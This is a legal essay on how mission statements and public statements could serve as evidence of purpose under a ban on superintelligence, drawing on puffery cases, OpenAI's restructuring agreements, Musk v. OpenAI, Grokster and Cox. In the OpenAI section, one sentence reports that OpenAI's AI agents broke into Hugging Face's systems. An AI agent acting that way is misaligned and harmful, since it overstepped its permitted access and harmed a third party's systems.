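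English law is more generous to a defendant whose statement contains both damaging and helpful parts. Since *R v Sharp* (1988), the jury may treat the whole statement as evidence of the facts, though the judge may point out that the excuses deserve less weight. If Safe Superintelligence were tried in London, the word "safe" would be admitted with the rest of the statement, and the company would not need a special rule to complete the quotation.

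## When mission language binds a company and when it is puffery

Once a jury has heard a company's mission statement, the company's lawyers may argue that nobody takes such language seriously. American judges often accept this argument when shareholders sue over corporate promises. They call the language puffery, meaning praise or aspiration so vague that nobody may rely on it. But mission language is sometimes binding. OpenAI has made commitments about its mission to two state attorneys general, and Elon Musk took the company to trial for allegedly abandoning that mission.

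Whether anyone can hold a company to its mission is a separate question from whether the mission shows what the company intends. A man who tells his friends he plans to run a marathon has given them evidence of his plans, even though he has no obligation to run it. A tenant whose lease requires him to keep the garden tidy may have no intention of doing so. Under a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, the court would need to know what the company was trying to do, so the mission's enforceability would matter only if it helped to show that purpose.

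### What judges have dismissed as puffery

The older cases are about advertising. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), the maker of a supposed flu remedy promised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still caught flu. When Louisa Carlill claimed the money, the company said the advertisement was a mere puff. The English Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the company had also said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), by contrast, an American appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, because "better" was too general to be a factual claim.

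Companies now often raise the defence when shareholders sue them for fraud. One well-known case involves Cigna, a health insurer that bought a seller of Medicare plans for $3.8 billion in 2012. In a 2014 code of ethics, Cigna's executives wrote of "a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do". Cigna told investors that it had "policies and procedures" for following the rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. But regulators sent it more than 75 notices of violations in under two years, and in January 2016 they stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. The share price fell, and shareholders sued.

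The investors who sued Cigna lost. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Cabranes (2019) wrote for a federal appeals court in New York that the company's code of ethics was a "textbook example" of puffery, because its statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. The claims based on Cigna's statements to investors failed for a similar reason, and Cigna had surrounded those statements with warnings about how complex the regulations were. Cabranes contrasted them with the statements of Jinkosolar, a solar-panel maker that had described its pollution equipment in detail and said its environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day. The same court had let investors sue over that description.

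The appeals court that covers California had reached a similar result in 2017, in *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard Co.* Hewlett-Packard had strengthened its ethics code after a spying scandal in 2006, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had spoken publicly about integrity. In 2010 the company concluded that Hurd had broken the code, partly by filing inaccurate expense reports. He resigned, the shares fell, and a pension fund argued that the code had misled investors. The judges held that the code was a statement of how the company wanted its people to behave, not a claim that they always did. Nobody could show such aspirations to be true or false. The judges also noted that federal rules effectively required the company to have a code, so it would make little sense to hold the company liable for fraud every time somebody broke it.

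Neither decision protects every vague statement. A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York Denies Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* explains that a New York trial judge later held that *Singh* had set no blanket rule for codes of conduct. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen report that the jewellery company Signet paid $240 million to settle a case in which shareholders had challenged such statements. Courts are less forgiving when a company's alleged conduct directly contradicts its code.

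### Why the defence does not transfer directly to a ban

The puffery defence depends on how a listener would take the words, so it does not settle the speaker's purpose. Fraud also requires a wrongful state of mind, but Cabranes did not need to consider what Cigna's executives were thinking, because the shareholders had already lost on what a reasonable investor would believe. A prosecutor under a ban would not have to show that anyone had relied on the company's words, so Cigna's argument would not defeat the prosecution.

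A sentence can also contain both puffery and a plain fact. "Better Pizza" was puffery about quality, but it also showed that Papa John's intended to make pizza. If a company says that it is building superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, the last five words are probably puffery. A judge might dismiss a shareholder's claim that humanity had not benefited, but a prosecutor could still use the words "building superintelligence" as evidence of the company's purpose.

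Calling a mission "aspirational" could even help the prosecution. The word helped Hewlett-Packard because shareholders usually cannot sue over a company's hopes. Under a purpose standard, however, the fact in dispute is what the company is striving for. A defence lawyer who told the jury that superintelligence was only an aspiration would concede much of the case, but not all of it, because purpose requires trying to achieve something and not just hoping for it.

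Judges use the puffery doctrine to end civil cases early, often before the company has handed over its internal documents. The doctrine isn't a rule of evidence, so a judge in a criminal trial could admit a vague mission statement and let the jury decide how much it proved alongside the other evidence.

The defence would do better to drop the "puffery" label and argue from the reasoning behind it. A statement too vague to be disproved may also be too vague to reveal an aim, because it would be equally true of a company building something lawful. The shareholder cases may have concerned a different legal question, but vagueness would be the same problem here.

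This argument is right about a lot of mission language, including OpenAI's original goal of advancing digital intelligence, xAI's goal of understanding the universe and Google DeepMind's promise to "build AI responsibly". It would be hard to infer a prohibited purpose from any of these alone.

A statement of purpose can be specific enough to be false. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to alter buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the company's trade. They actually wanted it to pay pressing debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit, and Lord Justice Bowen remarked that the state of a man's mind was as much a fact as the state of his digestion.

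Safe Superintelligence's claim to have "one goal and one product" is closer to the directors' statement than to Cigna's code, because research records would prove it false if they showed that the company spent most of its time on a shopping assistant. Meta's promise of "personal superintelligence" is harder to classify, though Zuckerberg made it more definite by defining the word for investors.

The ethics cases also differ because no regulation requires a company to announce that it is pursuing superintelligence. Hewlett-Packard adopted its code partly to meet legal requirements, so the code's existence was little evidence of what its executives wanted. When a company volunteers an unusual aim, the announcement is better evidence of what its executives want.

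### Purpose clauses and charitable duties

Mission language is most likely to bind a company when it appears in the certificate of incorporation, the document filed with a state to create the company. Most Delaware companies state their purpose there as any lawful business, which is not evidence of a particular aim. Charities have to be more specific. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes OpenAI's 2015 certificate, under which the non-profit was not organised "for the private gain of any person" and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable work.

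Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes a purpose clause, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In corporate law, a purpose clause sets out what an organisation exists to do and limits what its directors may do with its money. It does not record anyone's state of mind, which is what "purpose" refers to in criminal law. If the directors of a charity for sick children were tried for stealing from it, the court would look at the bank transfers before the certificate of incorporation.

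A non-profit's assets also carry charitable duties. Someone who accepts property for a charitable purpose can be bound to use it for that purpose, even after changing their mind. The public usually cannot sue to enforce these duties, so state attorneys general enforce them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

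### Public benefit corporations

Delaware also lets a for-profit company write a mission into its certificate by becoming a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has done. The directors must balance that public benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company's conduct affects.

The balancing duty is loose. Directors generally satisfy it if they are informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve their decision. Not For Private Gain points out that directors have no duty to put the mission first unless the certificate adds one. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives OpenAI's value as $852 billion, so 2% would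 be worth about $17 billion. For a company listed on a national exchange, a stake worth $2 million can be enough.

The choice of verb matters as much in the certificate as in a mission statement. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's early certificate, from 2021, committed it to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit but keep the same verbs. Anthropic therefore made developing AI part of its legally recognised public benefit, whereas OpenAI's clause refers only to ensuring that AGI benefits people.

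Even so, Anthropic's clause would be modest evidence of a prohibited purpose under a ban on superintelligence. "Advanced AI" includes many lawful systems, and the clause would not require the company to build unlawful ones. Delaware companies may pursue only lawful purposes, so Anthropic's directors could not defend an illegal project by saying that their certificate required it. If Congress passed a ban, they could keep developing legal AI without amending the certificate.

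### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

From 2019 OpenAI's non-profit controlled a commercial company that raised money from investors. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself, while the non-profit focused on charitable work in fields such as health care and education. A coalition of non-profits, unions and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the non-profit in control.

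The attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on conditions that made the mission more enforceable than Delaware's statute alone would have done. The main ones appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The new corporation's mission must be identical to the non-profit's, as stated in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation.
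- The non-profit's directors must "act in support and furtherance of the Mission".
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the non-profit can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model.
- The corporation must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission.

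OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to change the corporation's mission. The agreement gives the attorney general no express veto over the change, but disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. A blog post or web page comes with no such obligations.

It is less clear whether the charter binds the corporation. Jennings's office announced that the corporation would be "using the principles" in the charter to carry out its mission. California's agreement requires the corporation to publish the charter and describes it as containing those principles, but does not expressly require the corporation to obey it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomes the charter's inclusion, but explains that the promise to stop competing with a safer project would need to be in the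 corporation's certificate to bind it legally, and the certificate does not include it. If the corporation ignored the charter, the attorneys general could still argue that it had broken its agreement with them, though a judge would find it hard to enforce a promise whose details OpenAI would settle case by case.

The mission is also vague. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* argued that the corporation's charter should explain what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Alnoor Ebrahim, who noticed that the word "safely" was missing from OpenAI's tax return, told Fortune (2026) that it would be "hard to hold their boards accountable" for safety when the mission does not mention it. The agreements partly fill that gap by giving the safety committee its powers. But directors who must consider only the mission in safety decisions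 still have to work out what it means for safety.

Some evidence suggests that the arrangement affects OpenAI's behaviour. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain. The campaign nevertheless rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The campaigners, who are critics of the restructuring, acknowledge that they don't know what part the committee played in the events leading up to the break-in.

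### A duty to benefit humanity is not a duty to build

None of these agreements requires OpenAI to build AGI. Its binding duty is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and it could sometimes do that without building AGI itself. A charity that exists to protect a town from floods might build a dam, plant trees upstream or persuade people to move. If the government banned dams, the charity could still pursue its purpose by other methods.

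Not For Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, making the same distinction: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." The campaigners accept that building AGI is one way OpenAI has chosen to pursue its mission, but insist that any wish to build it must come second to the charitable purpose. They argue that the mission might require OpenAI to stop competing in some circumstances.

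OpenAI's certificate doesn't require it to build AGI, and its directors could obey both the mission and a ban. A prosecutor would therefore be wrong to tell a jury that OpenAI must have intended to build AGI because its certificate required it.

It helps much less if the prosecutor has other evidence, such as the charter, that OpenAI chose to pursue its mission by building AGI. If the flood charity had bought concrete and published plans for a dam, its lawyers could hardly deny that it intended to build one.

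The agreements contain some evidence of that choice. Jennings's announcement describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Those are her office's words, but in the California agreement OpenAI promised to reduce risks to teenagers and others "in connection with the development and deployment of AI and of AGI". This most naturally means that OpenAI expected to develop AGI itself. Its deputy general counsel signed the agreement, so the company could not easily dismiss the wording as a recruiter's exaggeration.

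However, the text concerns AGI and never mentions superintelligence. It also states that it will not determine either side's rights in other litigation, so in a prosecution it would be ordinary evidence, not conclusive proof. OpenAI's annual reports could be more revealing. If the company reports more capable models as progress toward its mission, it will be telling the public that it considers building them part of the mission.

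### Musk v. OpenAI

A federal court in Oakland had a chance in 2026 to decide whether OpenAI's early promises about its mission were binding. Musk, a co-founder, had given OpenAI about $38 million and left its board after three years. He sued in 2024, the year after he launched xAI as a competitor. By trial, he claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach by investing billions.

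Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk wanted about $150 billion redirected to charity, the for-profit structure undone, and Altman removed from the board. His complaint was about who controlled OpenAI and who profited from it. He didn't object to the company trying to build AGI, so even a complete victory would have done little to establish a prohibited purpose.

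Musk's case depended on what the founders had told one another. The judge and jury had to consider whether his communications with Altman and Brockman at the time had created a charitable trust, which would have bound OpenAI to use his money on particular terms. The charter dates from 2018, after Musk's direct donations had stopped, so it could not have set the terms of those donations and could only support his account of them.

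Musk's lawyers also had a journal that Brockman kept in the company's early days. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes an entry in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos.

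OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a non-profit forever. Its lawyers said Musk's donations came with "no strings attached", in the words of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*. They also said the company had restructured because competing with Google DeepMind was so expensive. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding the project when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a rival.

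OpenAI also argued that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for the charitable trust claim. His direct donations had stopped in 2017, and OpenAI had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he had not known about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide the issue before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

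After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had filed his claims against OpenAI too late. They answered only the timing questions on the verdict form and did not decide whether his allegations were true.

The verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it. She adopted it as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, which she suggested would make an appeal difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

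Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, said the decision was "a substantive one". It was substantive in that it ended the claims after a trial, but the court never decided whether OpenAI's mission was enforceable, whether Musk's donations had created a trust, or whether the restructuring had broken one. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk* that it was unclear "whether we ever will get to see" those issues.

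The trial may still have produced useful evidence about purpose. According to AP, Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". He was under oath and describing the founders' own reasons, so his testimony links OpenAI to AGI from the beginning more firmly than the founding announcement does. It doesn't show that the founders had already decided to build AGI themselves.

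OpenAI could still argue in a later prosecution that its mission was puffery. Judicial estoppel can stop a party that won a case with one position from taking the opposite position in another, but it would probably not apply here because OpenAI won on timing. The argument would still be awkward, because Savitt told reporters after the verdict that OpenAI was a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization" and called that a fact.

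## Cases in which public statements helped to prove purpose

The first prosecutor to enforce a ban on superintelligence would have no earlier conviction under it to cite. But American courts have long judged products and decisions whose legality depends on their purpose. The same lotion can be sold as a cosmetic or as an unapproved drug, and the same software can be distributed to serve libraries or to help people pirate music. What a company told its customers, its staff or the press has often helped courts determine the purpose.

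Most of these cases were civil, so nobody had to prove purpose beyond reasonable doubt. They are still the best available guide to which statements persuade courts and how much other evidence courts require.

### Intended use in drug and device law

Under federal law, a product is a drug if its seller intends it to treat a disease or, unless it is a food, to affect the structure or workings of the body. The saw palmetto case, *Whitaker v. Thompson*, showed that chemistry alone doesn't determine whether a product is a drug. A new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which usually takes years of trials.

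In 1969 a federal appeals court in New York applied this rule to Sudden Change, a lotion made mostly of water and a protein from cattle. The lotion tightened the skin for a few hours, and the seller's advertisements promised a "face lift without surgery". The court held that this promise made the lotion a drug. It added that the same liquid would stop being a drug if the seller dropped such claims.

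The FDA has separate regulations on intended use for drugs (21 CFR 201.128) and medical devices (21 CFR 801.4). The device regulation, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use by the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling, so a seller's private intent doesn't matter if all the visible evidence contradicts it. Officials can prove objective intent from labels, advertisements, oral or written statements by those people or their representatives, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

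Once officials have established a drug's intended use, other rules apply. The eCFR's *Drugs; adequate directions for use*, for example, requires directions that enable an ordinary person to use a drug safely for its intended purposes. A seller who promotes an unapproved use in a brochure but leaves it off the label can therefore break the law twice, by selling an unapproved drug and by labelling it inadequately.

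The FDA has found manufacturers' knowledge harder to deal with. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, and the manufacturer often knows that they do. The old regulations required a manufacturer with that knowledge to provide adequate labelling for the other use. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* explains that this seemed to make companies responsible for a use merely because they knew about it. In 2015 the FDA proposed deleting the provision, and it did so in August 2021.

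In its place, the FDA added a proviso that a firm is not regarded as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its approved product for that use. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations* describes the changes to the two regulations as almost identical. According to Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021), the FDA presented the amendments as describing the evidence it already used.

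The proviso protects only products that are already lawfully on the market, and the word "solely" means that knowledge still counts alongside other evidence. Drug companies had wanted the FDA to consider only their promotional claims, but RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule* reports that the agency refused because other evidence might be relevant too.

Congress could copy this approach in a ban on superintelligence. It might forbid projects based on their "intended capability", and let prosecutors prove that intention from a company's announcements, research plans and choice of hardware. It could also provide that a company selling lawful models does not intend to create superintelligence just because it knows that others might develop them further. Under the device regulation, a later seller can intend a different use from the original manufacturer. Similarly, a start-up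 that downloaded a free model and trained it towards superintelligence would have its own purpose, whatever the model's first developer had intended.

The comparison is weaker on the defendant's state of mind. A product's intended use determines what kind of product it is, and a first offence of selling a misbranded drug is a misdemeanour that requires no guilty mind. The American bill on superintelligence carries up to 20 years in prison. For a penalty that severe, a court would probably want proof of what the defendant knew or wanted, not just of how the project looked from outside.

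### Grokster and the heirs of Napster

Copyright law is more useful on that point, because the Supreme Court has had to decide a technology company's purpose when its product had both lawful and unlawful uses. In a 1984 case about Sony's video recorders, Sony knew that some buyers would copy programmes illegally, but most people recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court treated as lawful. The Court held that courts could not infer an unlawful aim merely from the sale of such a machine. A data centre under a ban would be in a similar position, because it too would have both lawful and unlawful uses.

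*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, that gave away file-sharing software. A statistician working for the film studios and record companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted works. The lower courts ruled for the software companies without a trial, because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not know about specific infringements as they happened.

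The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice David Souter wrote in the opinion that the 1984 decision did not require judges to ignore direct evidence of intent. A company is liable for its users' infringements if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The copyright owner must show that object through "clear expression or other affirmative steps".

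The evidence included many clear expressions of purpose, especially from StreamCast. Copyright holders had recently sued Napster, the best-known service for sharing music, and StreamCast wanted Napster's users. An executive wrote in an internal email that the company would be ready to "capture the flood of their 32 million users" if Napster closed. A proposed advertisement read, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" The chief technology officer said, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", and called this the best way to get into the news.

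There was less evidence against Grokster. Its name was apparently derived from Napster's, it had offered a similar program called Swaptor, and it had put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find Grokster. It had also sent users a newsletter promoting access to popular copyrighted works.

Souter considered these words together with what the companies had done. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network. Both made money from advertising, so their revenue grew as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. Souter accepted that the business model alone would not have proved an unlawful aim. He added in a footnote that a failure to filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent.

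The Court sent the case back for further proceedings without finally deciding whether either company was liable. Grokster settled later that year and closed its service. In 2006 a trial judge found StreamCast liable.

Some of StreamCast's advertisements were drafts, and the record did not show that users had seen them all. Souter thought this did not matter, because the evidence was meant to prove the companies' aim from their own statements. A prosecutor could make the same argument about an AI company's unpublished drafts. If a company's lawyers changed "we are building superintelligence" to "we are building helpful AI" before publication, the earlier version might be the more important evidence.

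A prosecutor might also use a company's finances as Souter used advertising revenue. If a company had promised investors returns that only superintelligence could plausibly produce, that promise would corroborate a mission statement that openly named superintelligence as the goal. The finances alone would be poor evidence, because investors also put enormous sums into ordinary software.

### Cox and the limits of knowledge

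The Supreme Court took up the subject again in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*, a case against an internet provider. Cox had received more than 163,000 notices that its customers were sharing music illegally. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) describes the record companies' argument that Cox kept known infringers to preserve its subscription revenue, while disconnecting customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court upheld Cox's liability for contributing to the infringement but ordered a new decision on damages.

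All nine justices ruled for Cox. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Sides 9-0 With Cox in Copyright Case* (2026) quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe" does not establish the required intent. The provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can now prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as StreamCast did, or supplied a service tailored to it.

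Cox had not encouraged infringement, and internet access has substantial lawful uses, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary of the decision, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Appeals courts had long accepted a looser test, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026) concludes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected that test.

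Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She based her opinion on the law of aiding and abetting, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*.

A company that sold ordinary AI and merely predicted that somebody would build superintelligence could compare itself to Cox. The comparison would work best under a law that required purpose. It would not help much if the law punished recklessness, as the American bill reportedly does, because *Cox* interprets copyright law and Congress can set a lower standard for a different offence.

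The decision may help suppliers more than developers. A chip maker that sells the same processors to hundreds of customers, knowing that a few want superintelligence, resembles an internet provider. Processors designed with one laboratory for its superintelligence project would look more like a tailored service. If a supplier praised the project's goal in a joint announcement, prosecutors could also quote that announcement against it.

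### Posters 'N' Things and the meaning of "intended"

*Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), a criminal case, shows that the word "intended" in a statute does not always refer to the defendant's aim. Lana Acty's company ran a shop in Iowa. In 1990 officers seized pipes, bongs, scales, substances for diluting drugs, and advertisements for products such as "Coke Kits" and "Free Base Kits". A jury convicted Acty and the company under a federal law against selling drug paraphernalia, which covered items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs.

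In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States*, Justice Blackmun (1994) interpreted "primarily intended" as a description of the goods, specifically how customers in general were likely to use them. The phrase did not refer to what Acty wanted, although the advertisements look like powerful evidence of that. Congress had based the law on a model statute that told courts to consider an owner's statements about an object's use, but it had left those statements out of its own list of factors. Blackmun thought the omission was significant.

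Some of the seller's words still mattered, because the list of factors included instructions supplied with an item, as well as the way a shop displayed it. Blackmun accepted that razor blades, which are not generally drug paraphernalia, might count as paraphernalia in a particular shop because of how the shop presented them. The same processors might likewise be judged differently in a laboratory whose internal guides explained how to use them to automate AI research.

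Blackmun also held that the seller must have known that customers in general were likely to use the goods with illegal drugs, and he rejected a requirement of purpose as inappropriate. He reasoned that a shopkeeper's purpose is to sell things, and she may not care what happens to them afterwards. If prosecutors had to prove a "conscious object" that customers take drugs, sellers could escape conviction by showing that they wanted only the money. The Court upheld the convictions.

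Justice Antonin Scalia and two other justices agreed with the result but thought the seller's intent should also count. In his view, a shopkeeper who sells a drinking straw and explains how to take drugs with it has sold drug paraphernalia, even though most people use straws for drinks.

If a ban prohibited systems "intended to become superintelligent", a company's mission statement would matter less under the majority's approach. A court might examine the system's design and likely capabilities, then ask whether the developer knew about them. Under Scalia's approach, the company's stated aim could itself bring an ambiguous system within the ban. Congress could avoid this dispute by specifying whose intention counts.

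The excuse that they wanted only to make money would be less convincing from AI executives than from a shopkeeper like Acty. Acty could profit from a bong whether or not the buyer used it with drugs, but a company that plans to make money by building superintelligence has made superintelligence its means, and therefore part of its purpose.

### Henry Ford's ambition

The other two comparisons concern the purposes of people running a company. In 1916 the brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the Ford Motor Company, sued because Henry Ford had stopped paying large special dividends. Ford owned 58% of the shares and controlled the board. The company had made almost $60 million in a year and had more than $50 million in cash. Ford had cut the price of his car from $440 to $360 even though he couldn't make enough cars to meet demand. He also planned to spend millions on mines, ships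 and a steelworks.

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, the Dodge brothers' complaint quoted what Henry Ford had told newspapers. He had said that his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to help them "build up their lives and their homes", and that he was therefore putting most of the profits back into the business. The Dodges used these statements as evidence that he was running the company for the public at their expense.

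Ford talked about his workers when he could have given an ordinary commercial explanation. Roe (2021) points out that Ford's company had a very profitable monopoly and needed large amounts of cash for its new River Rouge factory. The Dodges also made their own cars, so a large dividend would have financed a competitor. Washington Monthly argues that Ford could easily have won by defending his decision as business judgment, which judges rarely question.

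Cross-examined under oath, Ford confirmed what he had told the press. The exchange appears in the trial transcript published by Linda Kawaguchi, who quotes the scholar M. Todd Henderson calling Ford's evidence "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant".

In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a special dividend of about $19 million. The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and relied heavily on Henry Ford's testimony about his attitude to them. But it let him build his steelworks, because the judges did not consider themselves business experts.

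Ford's case should worry an executive who plans to dismiss a mission statement as public relations. Ford may have given an incomplete or flattering account of his motives, but the court took his words seriously because he repeated them when he testified and his price cut was consistent with them. An AI executive who told a jury that the company's superintelligence mission was sincere, and then described a training run designed to achieve it, would risk prison by making the same mistake.

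The case is a loose comparison because Ford openly admitted what he was doing with the money, and the dispute was about whether he was allowed to do it. An AI company on trial would more likely deny that it was building superintelligence.

### Craigslist's community mission

The directors of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, raised the company's mission in court themselves. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. Most advertisements were free, and about 34 employees worked from an old house in San Francisco. The auction company eBay bought 28.4% of the shares in 2004, in a deal worth $32 million, and launched a competing American site in June 2007.

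Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused. After six months of discussions with lawyers, they adopted three measures against it on 1 January 2008:

- A "rights plan" restricted eBay's ability to buy more shares or sell its whole stake to one buyer.
- An offer of new shares, on terms that eBay declined, reduced its stake to 24.9%.
- A change to board elections stopped eBay from choosing a director without the others' support.

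When eBay sued, the two directors said that the rights plan would protect Craigslist's public-service culture after they died, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chancellor William Chandler (2010) found they had proved that they personally believed Craigslist should not exist to maximise shareholders' wealth, and wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities. The way they had run the site for years supported what they said.

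Chandler nevertheless rejected their explanation for the rights plan. He called the distinctive "culture" a fiction invoked for the trial and found that they had wanted to punish eBay for competing. The two men already controlled the company, so restricting eBay's sale of its shares did nothing to preserve the culture during their lifetimes. Evidence also suggested that they had chosen the terms of the share offer to reduce eBay's stake to just below the 25% it would have needed to elect a director alone.

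Their mission was sincere, but Chandler held that the directors of a for-profit Delaware company could not use a rights plan to defend a policy that openly rejected making money for shareholders. He cancelled the plan and the share offer, and allowed the change to board elections.

Chandler treated the general mission and the reason for a particular decision as separate questions, and a criminal court would have to do the same. A company might sincerely want superintelligence one day and still start a training run to improve its translation service, so a prosecutor would need evidence connecting the mission to that run. The defence would face the same test if it claimed that a project was part of the company's mission to make AI safe, because a court could compare that claim with the timing, design and practical effect of what the company did.

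Chandler required the directors to justify the rights plan, and they lost partly because they failed to. An AI company would have one advantage over them in a criminal trial, because the prosecution would have to prove the company's purpose, and a weak explanation from the defence would not automatically make up for missing evidence.

### Which statements counted most

The most damaging statements named the forbidden use. StreamCast sought out the users of a service being sued for mass infringement, and the seller of Sudden Change promised a change to the face. Sony's advertisements for its video recorder, by contrast, encouraged people to "record favorite shows", which they could do lawfully. In this respect, Google DeepMind's aim to "build AI responsibly" resembles Sony's advertising, while Safe Superintelligence's promise of "a safe superintelligence" is closer to StreamCast's.

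The audience also mattered. An advertisement helps to bring about the use it describes because customers act on it, and an instruction to staff likewise helps to bring about the work it describes. A philosophical essay may only express an opinion. A mission statement falls between these, but it is nearer to an instruction if managers use it to choose projects or recruiters use it to attract researchers. Ford's statement to the press was an exception to this pattern, though he later confirmed it in court.

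Courts also compared words with conduct. StreamCast's software worked much as Napster's had, and Ford cut his prices while talking about sharing the benefits of industry. Craigslist's rights plan did not fit the reason given for it, so Chandler looked for another reason. Judges make similar comparisons in antitrust cases, where an executive's boast about destroying a rival can help explain an otherwise ordinary price cut.

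### Judging a machine that does not exist

The products in these cases already existed, and the main dispute was usually about how other people would use them. A ban on developing superintelligence would instead concern what the company itself was going to create. That difference helps the prosecution in some ways and the defence in others.

It helps the prosecution that an AI developer would produce the forbidden result itself, rather than through its customers. Cox could not decide what its subscribers did, so it would have been harsh to assume that it wanted every infringement it knew about. A developer chooses its own training methods, targets and tests. If its researchers tell it that a run is practically certain to produce superintelligence and it goes ahead, its knowledge is much stronger evidence of its aim than Cox's was. Under a strict purpose standard, a jury would still have to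 infer the developer's aim from that knowledge.

The lack of a finished product would help the defence. In *Grokster*, the studios could search the network and count the copyrighted files, and inducement required proof that users had infringed. Officials could buy a bottle of Sudden Change and read the label. With an early training run, a prosecutor would have much less physical evidence to check the company's words against. Weapons-control law is a closer comparison, because developing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a federal crime, but even then a laboratory can test the agent.

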